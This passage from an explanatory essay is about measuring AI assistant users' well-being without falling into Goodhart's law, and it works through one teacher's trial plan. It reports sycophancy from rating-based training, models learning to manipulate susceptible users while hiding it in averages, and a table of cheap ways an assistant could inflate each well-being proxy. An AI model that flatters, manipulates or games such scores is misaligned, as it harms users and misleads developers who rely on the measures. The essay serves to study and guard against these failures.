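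| Error in the scores | Winning score | Benefit of the winning policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Same variance as benefit | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Nine times the variance | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Nine times the variance, correlation of −0.5 with benefit | 8.6 | −0.6 |

A measure with more error gives the winning policy a higher score but leads to a worse choice of policy. A developer who compared two questionnaires by how much the assistant could improve its score on each would therefore pick the worse questionnaire.

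If benefit and error are unrelated, the winning policy is still better than an average one. In the last row, the policies that inflate answers most also tend to benefit users least. Flattery might work like this, since it pleases users and can leave their problems unsolved. The winning policy then does more harm than one chosen at random, and a wider search makes it worse. With a million policies, the winning score rises to 12.9 and the benefit falls to −0.9. When error has nine times the variance of benefit, any correlation between them below −1/3 makes the winner harmful on average.

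Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, with normal distributions, continuing to raise the score also raises the true goal, even if the goal and the error are related. They call this case benign, although the correlation between score and goal falls towards zero among the highest scores. But their proof assumes that the goal varies more than the error, so it doesn't cover the last row of the table. Nobody knows whether well-being ratings meet that condition across possible versions of an assistant.

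The normal distribution is also a favourable assumption because it makes extreme errors very rare. Perhaps most policies barely distort users' answers, but a few, such as making users feel guilty about a low rating, distort them enormously. Those few would then fill most of the top of the ranking. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme benefits, score and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. In an example Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, large errors mostly accompany small benefits, and the goal falls towards its lowest possible value as selection for the score gets stronger.

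More data would only partly solve the problem, because it reduces random error but not each policy's direct effect on users' answers. For a single user, even the random error would be large. In the earlier example, the user's monthly life satisfaction rating had a within-person reliability of 13% to 20%, and many of the real changes in her life have nothing to do with the assistant, so the share of her score that reflects the assistant's benefit could easily be below a tenth.

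*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to deal with, because the error in a score can be estimated and the score discounted accordingly. Discounting 10.2 to 1.0 would give the developer a realistic forecast. But if every score gets the same discount, the same policy still scores highest. To choose differently, she would need to know which policies' scores contain the most error, and that would require another measure.

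### Teachers and doctors

Some studies have compared students' and patients' ratings of professionals with later outcomes. The economists Scott Carrell and James West (2010) studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigned students to professors for compulsory courses and gave everyone in a course the same exam. Students of higher-rated professors tended to do better in the introductory course but worse in the advanced courses that followed. Carrell and West suggested that some professors kept closely to the material on the exam, while others taught a broader understanding that helped students later.

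Random assignment makes this strong evidence, but it comes from one military academy with standardised courses. Peter Cohen's 1981 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.43 between teachers' ratings and how much their students learned. Bob Uttl and colleagues reanalysed that literature in 2017, attributed the correlation largely to small studies, and concluded that ratings and learning were essentially unrelated. These meta-analyses mainly concern learning within the course, where Carrell and West also found that higher ratings went with better results, so they don't show whether the reversal in later courses is common.

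The evidence from medicine is weaker. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2012) analysed a national survey of about 52,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and were more likely to be admitted to hospital. They were also 26% more likely to die during the follow-up period (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%), after adjustment for health and other differences.

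The study did not assign patients to doctors at random. Critics have pointed out that very ill people may be more satisfied because they see their doctors more and receive more attention, and that adjustment may not remove the whole difference. In contrast, Cathal Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies in 2013 and found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. Patients can judge whether a doctor listened or explained a treatment, which may affect whether they follow it, but they are less able to judge whether they needed it. Similarly, an AI assistant's user knows whether the assistant understood her question, but may not know for months whether its advice was good.

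### How thumbs-up ratings produced flattery

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows what can happen when a model is trained on user ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update weakened the primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

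OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the flattery. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that some experts had raised concerns about the model's style before the launch, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement. The company went ahead because its other evaluations and trials with small groups of users looked good.

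Those trials were a poor check because OpenAI judged them partly by thumbs-up ratings and usage. A model that has learned to get a thumbs-up by flattering people will look better when judged by those ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how sycophancy affects people's judgement. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of them.

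They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Difference with the sycophantic model |
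|---|---|
| I was in the right | +1.03 |
| I am willing to apologise, change or otherwise repair things | −0.49 |
| The responses were of high quality | +0.46 |
| I trust the model's ability | +0.43 |
| I trust the model's integrity | +0.45 |
| I would come back with similar questions | +0.61 |

A developer who collected only the last four ratings would choose the sycophantic model. Asking users about regret might not reveal the problem either, because someone who is more certain she was in the right has less reason to regret what she did. Sycophancy could therefore lower stated regret while making a quarrel harder to repair.

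In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. A warm, human style had no more effect on their judgements than a neutral one, so making an assistant sound less friendly may not help. Believing the reply came from an AI didn't protect people either, although they trusted it less than one they believed came from a human. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect. Participants frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

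The experiments have limits that matter for the evening user. They had no neutral model for comparison, so some of the differences may reflect people's reaction to disapproval. Participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. The researchers heard only one side of the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The "dependence" in the title is mainly a stated willingness to return after one conversation, which is much weaker than being unable to do without an assistant. Still, random assignment makes it clear that endorsement changed both people's judgements and their ratings of the model.

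### Approval of conversations that may disempower

If an assistant's reward depends on people it can influence, it may get more reward by changing them than by helping them. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed mathematically that several common ways of defining an AI's goal can reward it for changing what people want. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues then trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those who were susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average rating would hardly reveal the manipulation.

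Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, looked for related patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these outcomes. A language model rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe in each relevant conversation.

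Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The classifier found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

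Many examples resemble the evening user's conversations. In some, the assistant called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's account, and told the user to leave. In others, it wrote complete messages that users apparently sent unchanged. Some users later regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me".

To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The text gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so they may be too small to influence training much.

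The ratings looked different when the harm had apparently already happened. Conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs still received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, probably because the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret. A thumbs-down can therefore help identify advice that a user already regrets. But it may miss distorted beliefs, because someone who has wrongly come to believe that her colleagues are conspiring against her may be grateful to the assistant for confirming it.

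The high approval has other possible explanations. People rated whole conversations, so they may have liked the useful parts and not the risky ones. The data don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Some people may also have a lasting wish to let someone else decide, in which case their approval reflects more than momentary pleasure. Differences in topic are a less likely explanation, because the pattern was consistent across topics. But people in distress may be both especially grateful for any attentive answer and more likely to ask an assistant to decide for them.

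Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated sample during the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New Claude models came out around that time, but users may also have become more comfortable confiding in an assistant, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. The classifier adds uncertainty too. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale it could still rate a mild case as moderate.

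Selecting the replies that people are predicted to prefer doesn't necessarily favor disempowering ones. Developers often train a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions as a reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of these preference models to choose the best. Choosing from more replies made the selected ones neither much more nor much less disempowering. The preference model had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the appeal of telling users what they want to hear. A model trained only on thumbs-up ratings might do worse.

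### The cheapest way to raise each proxy

Each of the five proxies has its own shortcuts. The table gives the one that would probably take an assistant the least effort.

| Proxy | Cheapest way to raise it without benefit | What this could look like for the evening user |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced affect | Ask when she already feels good, or amuse her just before she answers | The mood question appears after a joke and never after a quarrel |
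| Remembered experience | Add a pleasant ending | An hour of distress finishes with ten minutes of compliments |
| Life satisfaction | Lower her expectations or suggest a worse comparison | She hears often that most couples are unhappier than she is |
| Flourishing scale | Talk up the domains that depend most on interpretation | She rates her relationships higher because she now counts the assistant as a friend |
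| Stated regret or retrospective endorsement | Tell her she was right and leave out the alternatives | She never hears that couples counselling might have helped |

The effects of these shortcuts differ in how long they last. In the earlier example, about four of the user's 42 random mood prompts a week arrive during her sessions. If the assistant raises those four ratings by one point and has no effect on the rest of her day, her weekly average rises by 4/42, or about 0.1 points. But if it persuades her to expect one point less of life, every later life satisfaction rating could rise by one point. Ratings from random prompts throughout the day are therefore harder to inflate than life satisfaction ratings, as long as the assistant doesn't control when the prompts arrive. They do give the assistant an incentive to keep her talking, since doubling her session time would double the number of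 prompts it can influence.

Combining several domains in one flourishing score also makes shortcuts easier to find. An assistant can tell a user every night that her life has meaning, but it can't pay her rent or cure an illness. If the developer rewards the average of six domains, raising her meaning score by three points earns the same reward as raising all six scores by half a point.

A warm ending raises a user's later endorsement less than it raises their immediate rating. Hindsight simulation, in which people rate the assistant after seeing a simulated outcome, removes the reward for giving false hopes. But an assistant can still influence how the user interprets the outcome. Return visits are easier to increase than later endorsement, because people can want to use an assistant more while liking it less.

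### When the user adopts the score as her own goal

A score can also do damage without any training if the user starts trying to raise it herself. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) uses the term "value capture" for cases where people with rich and subtle values encounter simplified, usually numerical versions of them and begin to live by those instead. Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring mainly about steps. Nguyen worries partly that people stop working out for themselves what matters to them and accept a standard that an institution designed for its own purposes.

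Suppose the developer shows the evening user her well-being score every week. At first, the score helps her notice that she feels worse after certain conversations. After a few months, she postpones a difficult talk with her partner because it would spoil a run of good weeks. An assistant that shows her the ratings to help her think can cause this, especially if it adds targets, streaks or congratulations.

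Neth largely supports Nguyen's worry and tries to establish when pursuing a proxy makes things worse. His paper starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the value of a situation depends on many features, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one feature eventually means reducing another. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature left out of the proxy falls to its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, reducing it would free resources to raise the proxy further.

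One of Neth's examples fits the evening user if x stands for her calm and y for her friendships. Suppose the value of her life is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited time and energy mean that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

She starts with 3 points each for calm and friendships, for a total of 6. The assistant raises only her calm, because that is what the developer measures. At first this doesn't affect her friendships, and the total reaches about 6.6. After that, raising her calm further reduces her time with friends. At the maximum, calm is 4.25 and friendships are zero, so the total has fallen to 4.25 even though the measured score kept rising. If she had started with 2 points each, the same process would have raised her total from 4 to 4.25, so pursuing a proxy to the limit can still be better than doing nothing for someone whose life is going badly.

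To separate these cases, Neth proposes that the outcome will be worse than the starting point if the proxy ignores some feature that is now above its minimum, and losing that feature completely would leave the person worse off whatever she gained elsewhere. Many people would say friendship is such a feature. Neth criticises the different condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. Their condition also guarantees harm only if the ignored features can fall far enough.

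These results describe what happens when someone pushes a proxy to its maximum, but they don't show how soon the harm begins. An assistant also has limited control over a user's life. The user's sister may keep calling whatever the assistant does, which would stop the user's friendships from falling to zero. For moderate changes, calm and friendship may support each other. The model is a good reason to be careful about pursuing one score without limit, but not a reason to avoid measuring.

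Neth also leaves out part of Nguyen's worry. He assumes that what makes the user's life go well stays the same while the proxy rises, so there is always a standard by which she is worse off. In value capture, the standard she uses may change too. Neth suggests that people could pursue a proxy until things start getting worse and then stop, but acknowledges that this point can be hard to recognize. It would be harder still for a user who has come to judge her life by the score, because the score would still be going up.

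## Assembling a measurement plan for one user

Suppose a teacher asks an assistant for help because she comes home tense from work most days and sees less of her friends than she would like. The developer can offer her a version that mostly reassures her or one that challenges her more, and wants to know which is better for her. Before collecting any data, she and the developer should agree on what matters to her, decide what each measure is for, set the timing, and write down how the results will settle the choice. They should do this first because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a measure that favours the version they like.

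### Agreeing on what matters

The developer first asks the teacher what she wants to be different in six months, which may not be what she wants from the assistant tonight. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between people's stated long-term preferences and their immediate, often regretted desires. The teacher says she wants to feel more at ease at work and see more of her friends. She writes these goals down herself, because an assistant that helped with the wording could steer her towards goals that are easy to meet.

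She would switch styles if it raised her average by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 (very tense) to 10 (completely at ease). She now spends about four hours a week with friends and wouldn't accept an average below three. She is willing to let one friend answer questions about her but won't share her location.

Medical researchers have tried similar procedures. *The PREEMPT study* is the protocol for a chronic pain trial in which each patient and clinician choose two treatments to compare. The patient rates her pain daily in an app, then reviews the results with the clinician and agrees on a long-term plan. *StudyMe* (Zenner, Böttinger and Konigorski, 2022) describes an app that guides people through designing such trials for themselves. In the teacher's case, the developer owns both styles being compared and may profit more from one, so the teacher needs the right to change or refuse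 any question.

### Giving each measure a role

| Measure | Role | Who answers, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Ease at work, 0–10 | Target | The teacher, at two random times each working day |
| Hours with friends | Guardrail: an average of at least 3 a week | The teacher, on Sundays |
| Sycophancy in conversations | Guardrail: no higher than in the first month | An automated rater, on a sample of transcripts |
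| Life satisfaction, 0–10 | Held-out | The teacher, before and after the trial |
| How she seems to be doing | Held-out | Her friend, before and after the trial |
| Whether she is glad she followed the advice | Held-out | The teacher, three months after the trial |

Ease at work is the target because it can respond within days. Friendships matter to her just as much, but they change slowly, and adding them to the target would require the developer to decide how many points of ease an hour with friends is worth. Setting a minimum for her hours with friends avoids that choice. But a style that doubled those hours would get no credit for it, so she should still look at the hours herself when the trial ends.

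The sycophancy guardrail takes none of her time. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) consists of eight items that a reader scores from 1 to 5 after reading a conversation, and the paper tested three language models as raters on 838 conversations. An automated rater may make the same mistakes as the assistant, so people should check some of its scores, and they need her permission to read those transcripts.

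The held-out measures check the target, but each becomes less useful as a check every time the developer uses it. A developer who keeps revising the assistant until life satisfaction goes up has made life satisfaction a target, even if the assistant never sees the user's answers.

### Protecting the answers

People may answer more kindly when the thing they are rating asks the question. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, 1999) reported two experiments, each with 30 people, in which participants rated a computer more favourably when it asked for the rating itself than when they answered on paper or on an identical computer. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people. The original averages were 5.6 when the same computer asked and 4.5 when a different one did. In the replication, both averages were 5.7.

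Heyselaar suspects that people stop being polite to a technology once it is familiar. A desktop computer from the 1990s is also very different from an assistant that the teacher has confided in for months. *Media Equation Revisited* did report politeness among 63 people who had talked for ten minutes with an animated agent called Max. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will treat today's chatbots socially too, but it doesn't test this with ratings. Asking for ratings in a separate plain form is still a sensible precaution because it takes so little effort. The main drawback is that she may ignore a form more often than a question in the chat.

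Asking at random times makes it harder for the assistant to cheer her up just before a question, and waiting a while before asking gives her time to find out whether the advice worked. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer straight away, then again when they open an email that resembles the earlier conversation. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 follow-up ratings, on average 44 hours after the first ones. Their trust had fallen in 32 cases and risen in 8. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it to colleagues, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

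This shows that delayed ratings are feasible and can differ from immediate ones, but not much more. Of the five qualities that Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), and that result would not remain significant after correcting for five comparisons. Most of the conversations concerned homework. Delay also gives people time to forget what the assistant told them, and the extension missed conversations on their phones.

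The evidence for hiding measures from the assistant is indirect. MIT News describes a study of five language models in which condensing information about a user into a profile produced the largest increase in agreement sycophancy. A stored record of the teacher's moods might have a similar effect, though the study didn't test that. She can also reveal her answers in conversation. And the assistant can't respond to a decline it can't detect, so any answer that suggests she is in danger should go straight to a person who can help.

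The teacher's friend can notice things she doesn't report. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* found an average correlation of 0.51 between people's ratings of their own loneliness and ratings by people who knew them. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* gives a range of 0.30 to 0.55 for most personality traits, and researchers dispute which rating is more accurate when the two differ. These correlations compare different people, so they don't show how well a friend would notice a change in the teacher. The friend may also dislike the assistant, and would give up some time and privacy to answer. The user must choose who answers, since asking the evening user's partner, for example, could make a bad situation worse.

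The developer can also limit how strongly the assistant or the selection process optimizes the target. Choosing the better of two styles is much weaker optimization than choosing the best of 1,000. In the earlier example, where the policies that inflated answers most tended to help users least, choosing from two would lower well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 when choosing from 1,000. Weaker optimization also gains less from a good measure. When error and benefit vary equally and independently, choosing from two brings a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 when choosing from 1,000. The developer can also cap the target, for example by counting ratings above 7 as 7. Anderson and colleagues suggest training that explicitly bounds unjustified agreement and manipulation. These limits are still proposals for well-being measures.

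Periods without the assistant show whether its benefits last. They have better evidence behind them, since ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks in the trial were less lonely and had more social contact. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people who had used AI help gave up sooner and did worse on their own. If the teacher's ease falls in a week without the assistant, she may have become dependent on it, or she may simply miss something useful. Asking how she handled a difficult parent that week can help distinguish the two. She may need the assistant's help during the break, so she must be free to end it.

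### Timing and decision rules

The trial lasts ten pairs of working weeks. A coin toss decides which style comes first in each pair. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, favours this design because it compares treatments close together in time. The user doesn't use the assistant at weekends, so the effect of one style can fade before the other begins. Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, warn that discarding early data to avoid carry-over relies on untestable assumptions about how long it lasts, and a weekend's break relies on the same kind of assumption.

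Four weeks without the assistant fall at random between the pairs, bringing the total to 24 weeks. With 20 days without the assistant and 100 with it, the comparison can reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. If each prompt takes 20 seconds and the Sunday form takes a minute, she spends just over four minutes a week answering, or about an hour and three-quarters in all.

She and the developer then agree on these rules.

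- If she answers fewer than 70% of the prompts under either style, the trial settles nothing.
- A style counts as better on the target if the estimate, after taking other users' results into account, favours it by at least 0.3 points.
- The developer won't make a style her default if her time with friends averages less than three hours a week under it, or if sycophancy rises, however good the target looks.
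- She can stop at any time. The developer doesn't look at the comparison until the end.

The ban on early looks limits false positives. If the developer tested the results after each of the ten pairs and stopped at the first "significant" difference, they would pick a false winner between two identical styles about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

### Combining her results with other people's

At the end, the teacher has 50 days of ratings with each style, and her ease averages 0.8 points higher with the reassuring one. Her daily ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the standard error of the difference is

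√(1.5²/50 + 1.5²/50) = 0.3

Among other users, the reassuring style raised ease by only 0.1 points on average. Their true effects varied, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The teacher may really benefit more than most people, but an unusually high estimate is also more likely than others to include some luck. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* explains how to combine the two kinds of evidence by starting from the extremes. With no data on a person, the best estimate is the average for everyone else. With an extremely long personal record, other people's results hardly matter. Between these extremes, Senn takes a weighted average:

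combined estimate = w × personal estimate + (1 − w) × population mean

The weight w depends on how much true effects vary between users and how uncertain the personal estimate is:

w = 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.5

The combined estimate is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. A shorter or longer trial with the same personal result would change the weight.

| Days with each style | Standard error | Weight on her own data | Combined estimate |
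|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Her own data should sometimes get much less weight than this. In Senn's simulated asthma trial, patients differed little in how they responded, and each completed at most three pairs of treatments. Based on his figures, a patient's own results get a weight of about 14%.

The combined estimate of 0.45 has a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.87, and there is about a 76% chance that the true effect exceeds the 0.3 points she asked for. Schmid and Yang recommend this kind of statement because a person can use it directly. She might accept 76% for a choice that she can easily reverse, but want more certainty before one with more at stake.

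The standard error of 0.3 assumes that her days are independent. If neighbouring days within a week correlate at 0.3, the standard error rises to about 0.38 and the combined estimate falls to 0.37, which is still enough. The calculation also treats her as a typical member of the group. If her true benefit is unusually large, pooling will understate it, although pooling gives more accurate estimates across users. According to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*, the common statistical models for combining personal trials perform well when effects don't carry over. But no model can remove an error that all users share. If the reassuring style inflates all users' ratings, the population mean will be too high as well.

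### When a guardrail disagrees with the target

The reassuring style meets the target, but the teacher averaged 2.3 hours a week with friends while using it, below her minimum of three. She averaged 4.1 hours with the challenging style, so the developer keeps that style as her default.

The low figure could be chance. If her weekly hours have a standard deviation of 2, a ten-week average has a standard error of 0.63. That average would fall below three about 6% of the time under a style that left her true average at four hours, and about 94% of the time under one that reduced it to two. She wanted protection from a loss even before anyone could prove it, so the rule doesn't require statistical significance. But too many guardrails would make false alarms common. With four independent guardrails, each with a 6% chance of a false alarm, a harmless style would fail at least one about 21% of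 the time.

The developer now shows the teacher all the results, including her friend's answers. If the friend says the teacher has started cancelling plans, a recording error becomes less likely. The teacher may realise that in weeks with the reassuring version, she talked about her day with the assistant and no longer felt the need to call anyone. They could test a third version that reassures her about work but ends the conversation after 15 minutes.

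She can still choose the reassuring style, because the guardrail limits only what the developer does on her behalf. She may decide that a calmer term at school is worth fewer evenings out. But she should see what she would be giving up before she chooses, and the developer should ask her again in a few months.

Evidence that personal trials lead to better outcomes is thin, even in medicine. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found 12 studies that compared these trials with usual care, eight of which had published results. Only one showed a benefit on its main outcome, and it had not truly randomised its patients. Most of the studies were too small to be conclusive, and nearly 30% of participants dropped out of the largest, which ran entirely through an app. People may also draw their own conclusions from the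 results. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* reports that patients' preferences did not always move in the expected direction.

### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson and colleagues want providers to build similar ideas into an ordinary product. Providers would leave the standard assistant unchanged for tasks such as coding and add at least one widely accessible mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users would choose whether this mode acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the mode disagrees with a user, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

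In this mode, the assistant would also look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep, or reliance on it for everyday decisions. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and suggest outside support. Providers would disclose what each mode optimises and repeat their well-being tests after every major update. They would train on follow-up answers only "where validated".

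The paper argues for this design but doesn't test it or specify what validation would require. A reasonable minimum is that the follow-up answers predict held-out measures in new users, and still do so after a small amount of training.

**Paternalism.** Critics object that such a mode builds in contested values and that its pushback could become coercive. Anderson and colleagues propose user choice, reversibility and transparency as safeguards, but concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Users also differ in how much firmness they want. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback styles, one participant said a polite chatbot left them feeling "in charge of my final decision", while others found it too soft. This supports letting users choose, but choice offers less protection to someone who has come to depend on the assistant, which is why the teacher set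 her minimum before the trial began.

**Privacy.** Measuring long-term outcomes gives companies a reason to collect more data about people's lives. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept browsing records on the user's computer and asked permission to share the records for one event at a time, showing the period they covered. But their extension still had to read people's chats and emails to know when to ask, and one participant called the research "a bit personal". Besides the transcripts, the teacher's plan needs only a few numbers a week. She can withhold the transcripts if she gives up the guardrail that relies on them. Pooling needs separate consent because it uses her data to help other people. *N-of-1 Trials*, a guide to when personal trials in medicine need ethical approval, likewise distinguishes analysing each patient separately from combining their results. If her school provides the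 assistant, the school should never see her stress ratings.

Four minutes of measurement a week is a small burden for someone trying to change her working life, but too much for someone who wants recipes. Results from a few thousand volunteers would serve most users better than a personal trial, which makes sense mainly for those who want one and whose response might differ from the average.

Some would say that developers should never train on well-being scores, because of Goodhart's law. Developers could instead reward behaviour that they can inspect, such as honesty or asking for the other person's side of a quarrel, and use well-being measures only to check the results. Anderson and colleagues reply that product features alone can't reliably counteract training on users' immediate approval. But a developer can stop training on approval without switching to well-being scores.

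An absolute ban would also be hard to keep, because a developer who always releases the version with the best well-being results is selecting for those results even if no score enters training. Still, selecting among a few versions is slower and weaker than adjusting a model thousands of times, and people can inspect each version before release. On present evidence, developers should use well-being scores to compare versions, not to train them, and should never train on one user's answers alone. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training that takes long-term outcomes into account, and the results could change this judgement. Anyone who tries such training should decide in advance when to stop, for example if users' ratings rise over two releases while their friends see no improvement.
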